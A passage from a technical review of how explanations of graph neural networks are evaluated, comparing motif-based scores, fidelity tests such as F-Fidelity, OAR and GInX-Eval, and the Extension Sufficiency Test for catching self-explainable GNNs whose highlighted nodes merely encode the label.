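Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that sends only positive signals back through the network, ranked the relevant atoms best. But it passed the outlier test on only 41% of molecules with an empty answer, so it often highlighted something when there was nothing to find. GNNExplainer passed that test more often, but its AUC for atoms was close to chance.

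*B-XAIC Dataset* ranks the explainers by the mean of their two scores, but the scores are useful only when read separately. An explainer that gives every atom the same score would average 0.75, while the best combination of model and explainer in the study averaged 0.69.

### Did GIN learn the right chemistry?

*B-XAIC Dataset* argues that GIN's near-perfect performance suggests that it uses the appropriate chemistry, which would mean the low explanation scores are due to the explainers. But the paper's limitations section acknowledges that nobody can guarantee this, and the results support the inference for only some of the tasks.

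The inference fails most clearly for large rings. In the paper's discussion, GIN's F1 is above 98 on every task, but in its results the score is 92.98 for large rings and 92.90 for PAINS. Always answering "no large ring" would score about 91.8. Three versions of another network, ProtGNN, all scored 91.63 on this task, which suggests that they always gave that answer. GIN probably learned only a little about large rings, so a faithful explanation of its predictions needn't highlight them.

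The task of detecting more than four rings has a different problem. GIN's F1 of 99.62 is far above the constant answer, but a network can count rings without finding any. If hydrogen atoms are left out, the number of rings in a connected molecule is the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. Written as a sum over atoms, this is

$$\text{rings} = 1 + \sum_v \left(\frac{\deg(v)}{2} - 1\right),$$

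where $\deg(v)$ is the number of bonds that atom $v$ has to other atoms in the graph.

An atom with two bonds adds nothing to this sum, whether or not it belongs to a ring. An atom with three bonds adds one half, and an atom at the end of a chain subtracts one half. If GIN counts rings this way, a faithful explanation would highlight branching points and chain ends and score poorly against the declared ring atoms. GIN can easily count an atom's bonds because it adds up the neighbours' vectors. GCN averages them instead and reached an F1 of only 87.27, which is consistent with GIN counting rings this way but doesn't prove it.

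The inference is most convincing for single-atom tasks. An atom's element is part of the GNN's input, and anything else seems unlikely to predict boron with an F1 of 99.96. A low explanation score on these tasks is therefore probably due to the explainer.

GNNExplainer seems to fail even on the single-atom tasks. Its AUC for atoms has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.10. If that deviation is across the seven tasks, its average on the three single-atom tasks can't exceed about 0.67. This limit is better evidence against GNNExplainer than its overall average, which includes tasks where GIN may not use the declared answer. The other explainers also scored higher on single atoms than on rings, so their averages combine tasks on which a low score means different things.

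### When the same GIN scores 0.72 and 0.22

*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* shows how much the score can depend on the explainer. Its two tasks with known answers are BA-Reg 1, where a model predicts the sum of the node features inside a planted house, and BA-Reg 2, where it predicts the number of planted houses.

*Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions* compares GIN with its own additive model, AMIGA, and two older ones, GNAN and G-NAMRFF. An additive model computes its output as a sum of node contributions, which also serve as the explanation. The errors in the table are mean absolute errors, so lower is better.

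| Model | Explanation | BA-Reg 1: error | BA-Reg 1: attribution AUC | BA-Reg 2: error | BA-Reg 2: attribution AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | GNNExplainer | 108.4 | 0.94 | 0.17 | 0.72 |
| GIN | Integrated Gradients | 108.4 | 0.88 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| GNAN | Its own | 372.1 | 0.71 | 8.87 | 0.45 |
| G-NAMRFF | Its own | 441.2 | 0.50 | 4.91 | 0.54 |
| AMIGA | Its own | 4.2 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
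| AMIGA without graph structure | Not scored | 449.5 | none | 5.15 | none |

On BA-Reg 2, GIN predicts the number of houses almost exactly. GNNExplainer and Integrated Gradients explained the same trained networks, so the difference between their scores, 0.72 and 0.22, comes from the explainers. GNNExplainer's higher score shows that it is the better explainer only if GIN uses the houses to make its predictions.

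GIN may have a simpler way to count the houses. Each house adds more edges than nodes, so graphs with more houses have more edges for their size. If the graphs are all about the same size, GIN could estimate the number of houses from the number of edges. A faithful explanation might then highlight well-connected nodes outside the houses. In that case, the explanation that scored 0.22 could be the more faithful one, and GNNExplainer would be highlighting houses even though GIN doesn't detect them. We can't tell from the published scores which explanation is right.

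The two additive models, G-NAMRFF and GNAN, had explanation scores of 0.45 and 0.54 on BA-Reg 2, but neither had learned the task. G-NAMRFF's error was 4.91, only slightly lower than the 5.15 of AMIGA without access to graph structure. GNAN's error was 8.87 and varied widely between training runs. We shouldn't expect the contributions in such models to highlight the houses, so these low scores aren't examples of good models whose exact explanations miss the motif, and they don't belong in the four-case table.

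GNAN's contributions are also "exact" only in a limited sense. They add up to the output, but each node's score includes evidence from other nodes, so it doesn't show which node supplied the evidence. Suppose one node supplies evidence worth 1 and its neighbour supplies none. If GNAN gives neighbours a weight of 0.5, the uninformative neighbour still gets a score of 0.5.

AMIGA predicts and explains almost perfectly, partly because its design suits the task. Before training, it searches the graphs for small subgraphs that occur unusually often, and it describes each node by the subgraphs it belongs to. Its success shows that a model with suitable features can produce explanations that match the motif, but it isn't evidence about how to explain a GIN.

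### Do better models get better explanations?

If accurate GNNs learn the motif, explanation scores should rise with classification accuracy. *B-XAIC Dataset* reports this pattern, most clearly for PAINS, where better classifiers had explanations with higher AUCs. In its averages for three architectures, the pattern depends on the explainer.

| | GAT | GCN | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mean F1 over the seven tasks** | 86.4 | 92.4 | 97.7 |
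| **Atom AUC: Guided backpropagation** | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| **Atom AUC: Saliency** | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| **Atom AUC: Integrated Gradients** | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| **Atom AUC: GNNExplainer** | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| **Atom AUC: GraphMask** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Guided backpropagation and saliency score higher on better classifiers, but GNNExplainer scores highest on GAT, the weakest of the three. GraphMask stays at chance on all three. A researcher who used GNNExplainer would conclude that GAT is the easiest to explain, and one who used guided backpropagation would conclude that it is the hardest.

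The BA-Reg results don't follow the expected pattern either. GIN's error is 24% of the structure-blind AMIGA's on BA-Reg 1 but only 3% on BA-Reg 2. GIN therefore solves the second task much better, yet both explainers score lower on it. The comparison is loose because the tasks and graph sizes differ, but it shows that a well-fitted model doesn't guarantee a high explanation score.

Funke and colleagues explained one GCN at six points in its training, which kept the task and architecture fixed. They used BA-Community, which joins two graphs like BA-Shapes and adds node features, and measured the precision of the nodes the explanations selected. The last column gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between this precision and the GCN's test accuracy. It is 1 if both always rise together and −1 if one always falls when the other rises.

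| Explainer | Epoch 1 | 200 | 400 | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.07 |
| Gradient × input | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | −0.73 |
| ZORRO (0.85 setting) | 0.00 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.73 |

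The clearest example of an explainer finding a motif that the model doesn't use comes from epoch 1, when the GCN's weights were still random and it had not learned to recognise houses. The plain gradient method still had a precision of 0.94, higher than at any later point. It probably found the house because gradients in an untrained GCN are largest for nodes with many short paths to the node being explained, and most of those nodes are in the same house.

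ZORRO's precision of 0.00 at epoch 1 may be the more sensible result. ZORRO looks for nodes that are needed to preserve the GCN's prediction, and an untrained GCN may give the same prediction whatever its input. But ZORRO's precision was already 0.92 at epoch 200, when Funke and colleagues report that the GCN still couldn't distinguish houses from the base graph. They suggest that most explainers find the house once the GCN can distinguish the two communities.

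Funke and colleagues call the correlation in the last column "faithfulness" because they assumed that a better GNN should have better explanations, but their results led them to doubt this. Six checkpoints are also too few for a reliable correlation. Even if precision and accuracy were unrelated, a correlation of 0.73 or more in either direction would occur about 6% of the time.

Part of any link between classification accuracy and explanation accuracy can come from averaging explanation scores over correct and incorrect predictions. Suppose two GNNs both have explanations that score 0.90 on average for correct predictions and 0.50 for wrong ones. If one GNN has 95% accuracy and the other has 70%, their average explanation scores are 0.88 and 0.78, and the difference comes only from how many predictions each gets right.

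*GraphFramEx* found that most explainers did worse on wrong predictions than on correct ones across five real datasets, and only saliency still explained the wrong ones well. Without known answers, it measured how the prediction changes when only the explanation is kept and when it is removed. Saliency was also the best explainer overall on ten real datasets, although it had one of the lowest scores on every synthetic dataset with planted motifs. An explainer's motif score therefore poorly predicted how well it would do on real graphs.

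Researchers can avoid mixing correct and incorrect predictions by scoring explanations only for the correct ones. Longa and colleagues did this when they compared ten explainers on eight GNN architectures and six datasets. Differences in score between architectures then can't come from different numbers of errors, but they can still come from shortcuts, since a GNN can use a shortcut and still predict correctly.

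### Test graphs that separate the motif from the shortcut

To find out which row of the four-case table applies, researchers need graphs on which the motif and the shortcut predict different labels. Suppose that in training, every graph with a house has a star-shaped base and every graph with a ring has a tree-shaped base. A GNN could classify these graphs by the motif or by the base. If it is then tested on houses with tree-shaped bases and rings with star-shaped bases, a GNN that uses the motif will still classify them correctly, while one that uses the base will get them all wrong.

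The explainer should then run on the same conflict graphs. Because the motif and the base indicate different answers, each combination of prediction and explanation means something different.

| Predictions on conflict graphs follow | Explanations highlight | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| The motif | The motif | The explainer reports the model correctly |
| The motif | The base or other parts | The explainer is at fault |
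| The base | The base | The explainer correctly reports a shortcut |
| The base | The motif | The explainer finds the motif although the model ignores it |

Ordinary test accuracy can't show whether a GNN uses the motif or the base, because the two always agree in ordinary test graphs. A GNN might score 98% on those and 4% on conflict graphs, where the two disagree, which would be strong evidence that it uses the base as a shortcut. If it scores 60% on conflict graphs, it probably uses both, and describing the whole model as using only one would be misleading. Each explanation then has to be judged against the GNN's behaviour on that graph.

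The edited molecules of McCloskey and colleagues are conflict cases of this kind. In the amine example, the edited molecule still satisfied the declared rule, but the edit disturbed the shortcut, and the predicted probability fell. In the ADRB2 example, the edited molecule violated the rule but kept the charged nitrogen, and the probability stayed high. In both cases the prediction followed the shortcut. Sundar and Colwell added non-binding molecules that put similar conflicts into the training data, so a model ignoring one of the required fragments would make more errors.

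A conflict test needs a suspected shortcut, which for BA-2motifs is the average number of neighbours per node. This average is slightly higher in house graphs. Adding one edge to the base of a ring graph raises its average to that of a house graph without changing the ring. If the GNN now predicts "house", it probably relies on the average, and a low motif score for its explanations would be no reason to reject the explainer. If the GNN still predicts "ring", the test rules out only this shortcut, and the GNN may use another.

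Some shortcuts are almost impossible to separate from the declared answer. In a connected molecule, a formula using only the numbers of bonds and atoms always gives the correct number of rings, so no connected molecule can show whether GIN detects the rings themselves. Adding a separate chloride ion to a molecule with five rings would distinguish the two methods. The ion adds an atom but no bond, so the formula now gives four rings, and a network that relies on it would wrongly classify the molecule as not having "more than four rings". But B-XAIC removed such ions from its data, so GIN was not trained on any graph in two pieces, and its output might change just because the input is unfamiliar.

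Every edited graph has this problem to some degree. McCloskey and colleagues warn that simply deleting an atom can produce a chemically invalid molecule, and that the prediction may then change because the molecule is invalid. One control is to make equally large edits that leave both the motif and the suspected shortcut intact. If these edits change the predictions as often as the edits in the conflict test do, the test has measured sensitivity to editing.

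Conflict graphs would also improve the comparison Zhao et al. made between a clean and a biased GNN. Researchers could train the biased GNN on graphs that contain the motif but in which only the base predicts the label, then use conflict graphs to check that each GNN learned the intended feature. A good explainer should then score well against the motif on the clean GNN and badly on the biased one.

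## Do tests that remove or keep the highlighted part settle faithfulness?

Researchers can compute a motif score without running the GNN again, so the score would be the same even if the GNN used none of the highlighted edges. Fidelity tests rerun the GNN after deleting either the highlighted part of a graph or everything else, and measure how much the output changes. They need no answer key, so they also work on real data.

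Tests that remove or keep the highlighted part are better evidence of faithfulness than a motif score, but they don't settle the question. Deleting part of a graph can produce an input so unusual that the GNN's output on it means little. Some networks also highlight nodes that pass the tests without being the reason for the prediction.

### Necessity, sufficiency and a score that combines them

Let $p(G)$ be the probability that the GNN gives its predicted class on the full graph $G$, and let $S$ be the explanation. The two fidelity measures are

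$$\mathrm{Fid+} = p(G) - p(G \setminus S), \qquad \mathrm{Fid-} = p(G) - p(S).$$

An explanation is necessary if removing it changes the prediction, which gives a high Fid+. It is sufficient if keeping only the explanation preserves the prediction, which gives a Fid- near zero.

Suppose a GNN gives a molecule a probability of 0.90 of being mutagenic. Without the highlighted part the probability falls to 0.35, and with the highlighted part alone it is 0.80. Fid+ is then 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and Fid- is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10.

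*GraphFramEx* combines the two in a characterization score, the weighted harmonic mean of Fid+ and 1 − Fid-:

$$\mathrm{charact} = \frac{w_+ + w_-}{\dfrac{w_+}{\mathrm{Fid+}} + \dfrac{w_-}{1-\mathrm{Fid-}}}.$$

With equal weights, the molecule's explanation scores 2 × 0.55 × 0.90 / (0.55 + 0.90) = 0.68. The harmonic mean is low whenever either part is low. An explanation that is perfectly sufficient but has a Fid+ of only 0.05 scores 0.10, whereas its ordinary average would be 0.53.

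*GraphFramEx* counts changes in the predicted label and ignores changes in probability that leave the label the same. If the molecule has only two possible labels, then removing the explanation changes the predicted label and keeping only the explanation doesn't, so Fid+ is 1, Fid- is 0 and the combined score is 1 instead of 0.68. *GInX-Eval* lists both the label and probability versions and takes absolute differences, so a rise in probability from 0.90 to 0.97 with only the explanation kept counts as a loss of 0.07. Fidelity values from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers use the same version.

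The combined score can also mislead when researchers compute it from averages. Suppose half of an explainer's outputs are necessary but not sufficient, and the other half are sufficient but not necessary. If fidelity is measured by changes in the predicted label, Fid+ and 1 − Fid- are both 0.50, and the combined score is also 0.50, even though no explanation is both necessary and sufficient.

Necessity and sufficiency scores do differ in practice. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* introduced CF², an explainer that searches for edges that are both necessary and sufficient. It compared CF² with three other explainers on a trimmed set of molecules in which a nitro group on a benzene ring always goes with mutagenicity. The last column is the characterization score with equal weights, which is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it.

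| Explainer | Average edges | Label changes without the explanation | Label stays with the explanation alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-GNNExplainer | 7.7 | 96% | 7% | 0.14 |
| Gem | 15.0 | 83% | 76% | 0.80 |
| GNNExplainer | 15.0 | 72% | 97% | 0.83 |
| CF² | 15.0 | 97% | 100% | 0.99 |

CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small set of edges whose removal changes the label. Cutting a few bonds is enough to break up the nitro group and its ring, but those few bonds alone don't make the GNN predict "mutagenic". GNNExplainer looks for edges that preserve the prediction, so its explanations are usually sufficient but often contain bonds the GNN doesn't need. CF² scores best partly because its training objective closely matches the metrics in the table.

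A Fid+ of zero can mean that the GNN ignored the removed part, or that it used the part but didn't need it. If a GNN predicts "ring" by default in BA-2motifs, deleting the ring changes nothing, and the zero correctly reflects that the GNN never used it. But if either of two nitro groups is enough for the prediction, removing one also changes nothing, even if the GNN uses both.

Both measures also depend on the size of the explanation. The whole graph is always a sufficient explanation of itself, and deleting it leaves nothing to classify, so an explainer that highlights everything can score well on both. For this reason, *GraphFramEx* limits explanations to ten edges in its main comparison on real data. At that size, most explainers gave sufficient explanations, but only saliency, occlusion (which deletes one edge at a time) and a distance baseline had a Fid+ above 0.6 in any setting. Deleting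 the edges nearest to a node probably cuts it off from its neighbours, which would change many predictions whatever the GNN had learned, so a high Fid+ for those edges is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it seems.

### Failures that a motif score cannot detect

Himmelhuber and colleagues, whose AUCs for GNNExplainer on the house were between 0.93 and 0.98, also thresholded the edge scores and ran a GNN on the resulting explanations. On BA-Shapes, this changed the predicted label in 18% to 39% of cases, depending on the explainer. In those cases, the subgraph a user would see isn't sufficient for the prediction it is supposed to explain, a problem that an attribution AUC can't detect.

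Thresholding can cause such failures even when GNNExplainer has met its objective, because that objective applies to the weighted graph. Many edges with weights of 0.3 might jointly contribute to the prediction. A cut-off at 0.5 deletes all of them and raises the remaining weights to 1, so the GNN receives a different graph from the one GNNExplainer optimized.

Fidelity tests should also expose explainers that highlight the motif even when the model doesn't use it. The plain gradient method had a precision of 0.94 on a GCN with random weights. If that GCN gives nearly the same output for any input, deleting the house motif will barely change the output, and Fid+ will be close to zero despite the high precision.

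But the label changes that Himmelhuber and colleagues counted don't prove that the explanations left out something the GNN uses. The GNN never saw a house without its base graph, or half a house, in training, and this could also explain the changes.

### The trouble with cut-up graphs

A network's output can be close to arbitrary when its input is out of distribution, meaning unlike the training data. Fidelity tests therefore share the problem of the edited molecules, since a prediction may change only because the new graph is unusual. Graphs are especially prone to this problem because an edge is either present or absent, and deleting one bond can leave a molecule that couldn't exist. An image can be changed more gradually, for example by darkening a pixel slightly, and still be an ordinary photograph.

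*GInX-Eval* illustrates the problem on MUTAG. It cut explanatory fragments out of toxic molecules and compared a trained GIN's vectors for these fragments with its vectors for whole molecules. The toxic fragments lay closer to the non-toxic molecules, and the GIN classified them as non-toxic. Fid- would count these fragments as insufficient, although chemically they are valid toxic groups.

A test that keeps only the highlighted part can also overrate an explanation. In *Evaluating Post-hoc Explanations for Graph Neural Networks via Robustness Analysis*, Fang, Liu and colleagues give the example of a GNN that receives only a carbon–chlorine fragment, which isn't mutagenic, and still predicts "mutagenic". The fragment then looks sufficient although it contains no evidence for the label.

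To see how much this matters for rankings, *GInX-Eval* computed fidelity for the real explainers and its three artificial ones: the answer key ("Truth"), the inverted key ("Inverse") and random weights ("Random"). Truth had a Fid- of about 0.5 on every dataset with an answer key except Benzene. Random scored as the most sufficient of all the explainers on BA-2motifs, and Inverse did on a dataset of handwritten digits. Rankings also depended on whether the test deleted edges or only set their weights to zero. The top three explainers differed between the two procedures on five of the six datasets.

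Truth's poor score has two possible causes. The GNNs may have made unreliable predictions on unfamiliar subgraphs, or they may not have used the declared motifs, in which case the poor score was correct. The paper acknowledges that fidelity scores alone can't distinguish between the two.

### Four ways to make the test graphs less unusual

The proposed remedies either change the graph less or train a model to cope with the changes. The table uses illustrative settings to show what these remedies would do to a graph with 60 edges and a six-edge explanation.

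| Test | Edges deleted from the explanation | Changes to the rest of the graph | Model that classifies the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fidelity | All 6 for Fid+ | All 54 deleted for Fid- | The original |
| Robust fidelity, rate of one half | 3 at random | 27 deleted at random | The original |
| F-Fidelity, same rate, cap of 10% | 3 at random | 6 deleted at random | A fine-tuned copy |
| SimOAR, limit of 10% | None | 6 edges added or deleted at random | The original |
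| Fine-tuning after removal, top 10% | All 6 | None | A copy fine-tuned on such graphs |

**Robust fidelity** deletes a random fraction of the explanation, or of the rest, and repeats this many times. With $\alpha^+$ for the fraction and $\chi^+$ for the random deletion, the necessity version for a graph $G$ with label $y$ is

$$\mathrm{RFid+} = \mathbf{1}[f(G) = y] - P\big(f(\chi^+(G, \alpha^+)) = y\big),$$

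averaged over the test graphs. If $\alpha^+$ is 1, the test deletes the whole explanation and reduces to ordinary Fid+. A smaller fraction keeps the graph closer to the original. The sufficiency version works in the same way on the edges outside the explanation. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, point out two remaining weaknesses. A fragile classifier may fail after even a small deletion, and half of a very large explanation is still a lot to delete.

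Their own measure, **F-Fidelity**, first fine-tunes a copy of the model on inputs with random parts removed, up to a share $\beta$ of the input. The test then never deletes more than that share, so its inputs resemble those used in fine-tuning. Because the random deletions don't depend on any explanation, one fine-tuned copy can be used to test all explainers.

To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took a reasonable explanation and replaced growing shares of it with noise. A less noisy version should always rank higher. They correlated each necessity test's ranking with the correct one, on a scale where −1 is the right order and 1 is the reverse. On GradCAM explanations of a CIFAR-100 image classifier, ordinary Fid+ scored 0.81, so it nearly reversed the order. Robust fidelity scored 0.20 and F-Fidelity −0.60. On explanations from a gradient method, robust fidelity and F-Fidelity both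 scored −1. The main experiments used images, time series and text, so the results are only indirect evidence about graphs. The check also assumes that the original explanation was good.

F-Fidelity can also help choose K without an answer key. Suppose the 20 most influential edges of a 100-edge graph matter equally, and the test deletes half of the top K edges, up to a cap of 10% of the graph's edges. As K grows from 1 to 20, the test deletes a larger number of influential edges, up to ten, and the score rises. Beyond 20, it still deletes only ten edges but draws them from a longer list that includes less influential ones, so the score falls. The score therefore peaks at K = 20, the size of the influential group. Zheng and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but only for an explainer that already ranks the edges correctly and under strong assumptions about how edges contribute.

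**OAR** (OOD-resistant adversarial robustness) leaves the explanation intact and randomly adds and deletes edges elsewhere. If the explanation contains what the GNN needs, the prediction should hardly change. Fang and colleagues also train a second network, a variational graph autoencoder, to reconstruct graphs from the dataset. It reconstructs unusual graphs badly, and OAR gives less weight to the GNN's predictions on those graphs. Training the autoencoder took 93.7% of the running time on a digit dataset of 70,000 graphs. **SimOAR**, a simpler version, drops the autoencoder and limits the number of edge changes instead. Both measures test only sufficiency.

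Fang and colleagues argue against another fix, in which a generative model fills in the missing part of the graph. In their molecules, chlorine often occurs with an amino group, so a generative model trained on them would tend to add an amino group to a chlorine fragment. The GNN would then predict "mutagenic", and the chlorine would look responsible.

*GInX-Eval* tests each explainer by **fine-tuning after removal**. It deletes the 10% of edges the explainer ranks highest from all training and test graphs, fine-tunes the GNN on what remains, and measures test accuracy. It then repeats this for 20%, 30% and so on. The GInX score is one minus the accuracy, so a high score means the deleted edges contained information about the label that the GNN couldn't recover from the rest.

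The paper ran Truth and Inverse as controls on a dataset where each graph contains a house or a grid. With fine-tuning, accuracy dropped sharply once Truth had removed 10% of the edges but didn't drop under Inverse, which removes the irrelevant edges first. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under Inverse too. Deleting irrelevant edges had changed the predictions, which is direct evidence for the out-of-distribution objection.

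The third control is less reassuring, because Random lowered accuracy about as much as Truth on every dataset with an answer key except Benzene. The paper suggests that random deletion usually removes a few motif edges, which is enough to destroy the motif. A test that barely separates the right answer from random edges is a poor basis for ranking real explainers. Gradient methods did worse than Random on most datasets, although they had looked better than GNNExplainer under ordinary fidelity.

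Retraining can also leak the label through the pattern of deletions. Suppose an explainer deletes bonds next to nitrogen in mutagenic molecules and bonds next to oxygen in all others. The fine-tuned GNN can learn to predict the label from which atoms have lost their bonds. Accuracy then stays high, and the deleted bonds look unimportant even if the original GNN depended on them. Zheng and colleagues designed their explanation-independent deletions to avoid this.

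A more basic problem with both fine-tuning methods is that they test a different model from the one the explainer explained. If the house and the type of base graph both predict the label, the original GNN may use only the house. After an accurate explainer has removed the houses, the fine-tuned GNN can use the base graph instead and keep its accuracy. The test then counts the explanation as uninformative, even though it was right about the original GNN. Fine-tuning on random deletions may shift the model less, but a network trained on graphs with missing edges could still learn to rely on evidence that the original didn't use.

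### Does agreement with the motif score validate a fidelity test?

Researchers often choose between competing tests by checking which one agrees best with the answer key. *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations* provides evidence of this sort, having found a strong correlation between rankings by its combined score and rankings by the answer key. The combined score put the paper's four explainers in the same order as F1 against the motif on all three datasets, a Kendall's tau of 1.00. When accuracy replaced F1, tau was 1.00 on Tree-Cycles and 0.66 on the other two datasets, which corresponds to one swapped pair of explainers.

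With four explainers, a random ranking would match perfectly one time in 24, so three perfect matches are unlikely to be luck. But some margins are small. On BA-Shapes, Gem beat GNNExplainer by 56.5 to 55.9 on the combined score, and a slightly different test set could have reversed their order.

Fang and colleagues validated OAR in much the same way. They ranked six explainers by OAR and by recall of the motif, then measured how closely the two rankings agreed, using what they call Kendall correlation. The published values match the share of the 15 pairs of explainers that both rankings put in the same order, so chance is 0.5, not the usual 0. OAR scored between 0.93 and 1.00 on four datasets. A removal-based test scored 0.73, 0.67, 0.33 and 0.73, with the below-chance score of 0.33 coming from the digit graphs.

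Validating a fidelity test by its agreement with the motif ranking is circular unless the GNN is known to use the motif. If the GNN has learned a shortcut, a good fidelity test should contradict the motif ranking by placing an explainer that highlights the shortcut above one that highlights the motif. Choosing the test that agrees best with the motif ranking would then select one that favors the wrong explainer. Researchers would cite its results as evidence that high motif scores go with faithfulness, although they had chosen the test because it agrees with those scores.

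Fang and colleagues concede that the ground truth might not match the GNN's decision process exactly, but they use it as a reference because it contains enough information about the label to be helpful. This is reasonable when other evidence, such as predictions on conflict graphs, shows that the GNN relies on the motif. Without such evidence, agreement between the two scores shows only that they favour the same explainers.

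The noise experiment with F-Fidelity does not use the motif, but it still needs a good explanation to start from. Another approach is to start with explanations known to be bad and count how many each test rejects.

### How a highlighted node can encode the label

In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) study self-explainable GNNs, in which an extractor $e$ and a classifier $g$ are trained together. The classifier receives only the subgraph that the extractor selects, so it seems that this subgraph must explain the prediction.

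Their counterexample is a dataset called RBGV, for red, blue, green and violet. Each graph contains many red and blue nodes, and its label is 1 if blue nodes outnumber red ones and 0 otherwise. Each graph also contains exactly one green node and one violet node. These two are the same in every graph, so they contain no information about the label.

A network can still classify every graph correctly while highlighting only the green or violet node. The extractor selects the violet node if blue nodes outnumber red ones, and the green node otherwise. The classifier then outputs 1 for violet and 0 for green.

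The extractor encodes the label in which node it selects. A user who sees the violet node highlighted would conclude that violet matters for class 1, although every class 0 graph also contains the violet node. The real reason for the prediction is the majority of blue nodes, and the explanation includes none of them. Another network could use green for class 1 and violet for class 0 with the same accuracy, so two perfect models could give opposite explanations of the same graph.

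Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs for self-explainable GNNs, including GSAT and SMGNN, can reach the lowest possible expected loss in this way. The proof assumes that the extractor's selections are all-or-nothing and that some nodes occur in every graph. It shows that such solutions exist, but not how often training finds them. The extractor and classifier must also be trained together. An explainer applied to a finished GNN can't train that GNN to respond to a code, though it may still find odd fragments that happen to trigger the right class.

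Fidelity tests can miss the problem completely. In a graph with a red majority, the network highlights the green node. If the test keeps only that node, there are zero red and zero blue nodes, the extractor selects green again, and the prediction stays at 0, so the explanation looks sufficient. If the test deletes the green node, the classifier no longer receives the input it needs to output 0, so the prediction can change and the explanation looks necessary. The green node could therefore get a characterization score of 1. Tests that delete only edges do no better, because deleting edges doesn't change the number of red and blue nodes.

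People can also produce plausible but unfaithful explanations on purpose, so a high motif score is no protection against deception.

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

To catch such cases, Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST). It keeps the explanation $R$ and tries out many different subsets of the rest of the graph:

$$\mathrm{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(g(e(G)),\, g(e(G'))\big),$$

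where $d$ measures the difference between two outputs. If $R$ is truly sufficient, the prediction should survive whatever else is present, and EST should be near zero.

Suppose an RBGV graph has five blue and three red nodes, and the network highlights the violet node. One subset that keeps the violet node also has the green node, all three red nodes and only two of the blue ones. Red nodes now outnumber blue ones and the prediction changes to 0, so the violet node wasn't sufficient. Ordinary Fid- tests only the subset that contains nothing but the explanation, while EST also includes all the subsets between that one and the full graph.

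A graph usually has far too many subsets of nodes to try them all, so in practice EST samples a fixed number. This small graph has nine nodes besides the violet one, which gives 512 subsets, and each additional node doubles that number.

Azzolin and colleagues compared EST with older tests on networks whose explanations they knew to be unfaithful. Each test could try up to 50 changes per graph. A sufficiency test rejected an explanation if any change altered the label, and a necessity test rejected it if any change left the label the same. The table shows the percentage of SMGNN's explanations that each test rejected, so higher is better. MNISTsp contains handwritten digits turned into graphs of small image patches, and SST2P contains sentences labelled by sentiment.

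| Test | RBGV | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fid- | 12 | 88 | 59 | 8 |
| Fid+ | 20 | 58 | 5 | 44 |
| Robust Fid- | 0 | 99 | 72 | 4 |
| Robust Fid+ | none | 75 | 65 | none |
| Swapping the rest with another graph's | 0 | 99 | 99 | 14 |
| EST | 48 | 100 | 96 | 54 |

Every older test worked on some datasets and failed badly on others. Fid+ rejected only 5% of the bad explanations on MUTAG, and robust Fid- didn't reject any on RBGV. EST was the most consistent, but it accepted about half of the bad explanations on RBGV and SST2P. Many of its misses on RBGV probably occurred because a random subset of red and blue nodes often has the same majority colour as the full set. With more samples, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%. "None" marks datasets where the explanations had no edges to delete.

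The same failure arose unintentionally when Azzolin and colleagues trained the networks with their usual losses, using settings that favour small explanations. All values in the table are percentages, and the attribution AUC is available only for the digits.

| Dataset | Network | Classification accuracy | Attribution AUC | Rejected by EST | Rejected by Fid- |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNISTsp | GSAT | 94.7 | 82.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
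| MNISTsp | SMGNN | 86.8 | 43.2 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| RBGV | GSAT | 100.0 | none | 59.3 | 12.0 |
| RBGV | SMGNN | 98.9 | none | 86.8 | 54.1 |
| SST2P | GSAT | 84.0 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SST2P | SMGNN | 83.0 | none | 4.3 | 1.7 |

On the digits, GSAT highlighted the digit itself, and SMGNN highlighted patches of background. SMGNN's AUC of 43.2 would have raised suspicion, but by itself it fits more than one of the four cases in the previous section's table, since a network might really classify digits by their background. When EST kept the highlighted patches and removed others, the prediction nearly always changed, so SMGNN also depended on patches it didn't highlight. Fid- rejected 69% of the same explanations on average, but its rate varied by about 29 percentage points between training runs.

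EST also has false alarms. Some of the subsets it tries are strange graphs, and the prediction may change for that reason alone. Because EST takes the maximum, a single strange subset is enough to reject a faithful explanation, and a larger budget makes this more likely. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting a false explanation worse than rejecting a true one. GSAT's 2.4% on the digits suggests that the false-alarm rate can be low, at least for that network. Robust fidelity and SimOAR stay closer to familiar graphs, so they risk fewer false alarms but are more likely to miss the change that would expose a bad explanation.

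EST also doesn't detect redundant parts. If an explanation contains everything the network needs, adding irrelevant nodes can't cause a rejection. If the explanation is the entire graph, nothing is left to vary, so EST is always zero. This is why GSAT got a perfect result on SST2P, where it highlighted every word of the sentence.

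## Do the same scores work for circuits inside transformers?

AUC and precision also work for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because finding a circuit in one means scoring the edges of a graph. The main difference is that the known answer is now part of the model's own computation, so an explanation that matches the true circuit describes what the model does. A planted house determines the labels in the data, but a GNN trained on that data may or may not use it.

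### A transformer as a graph of components

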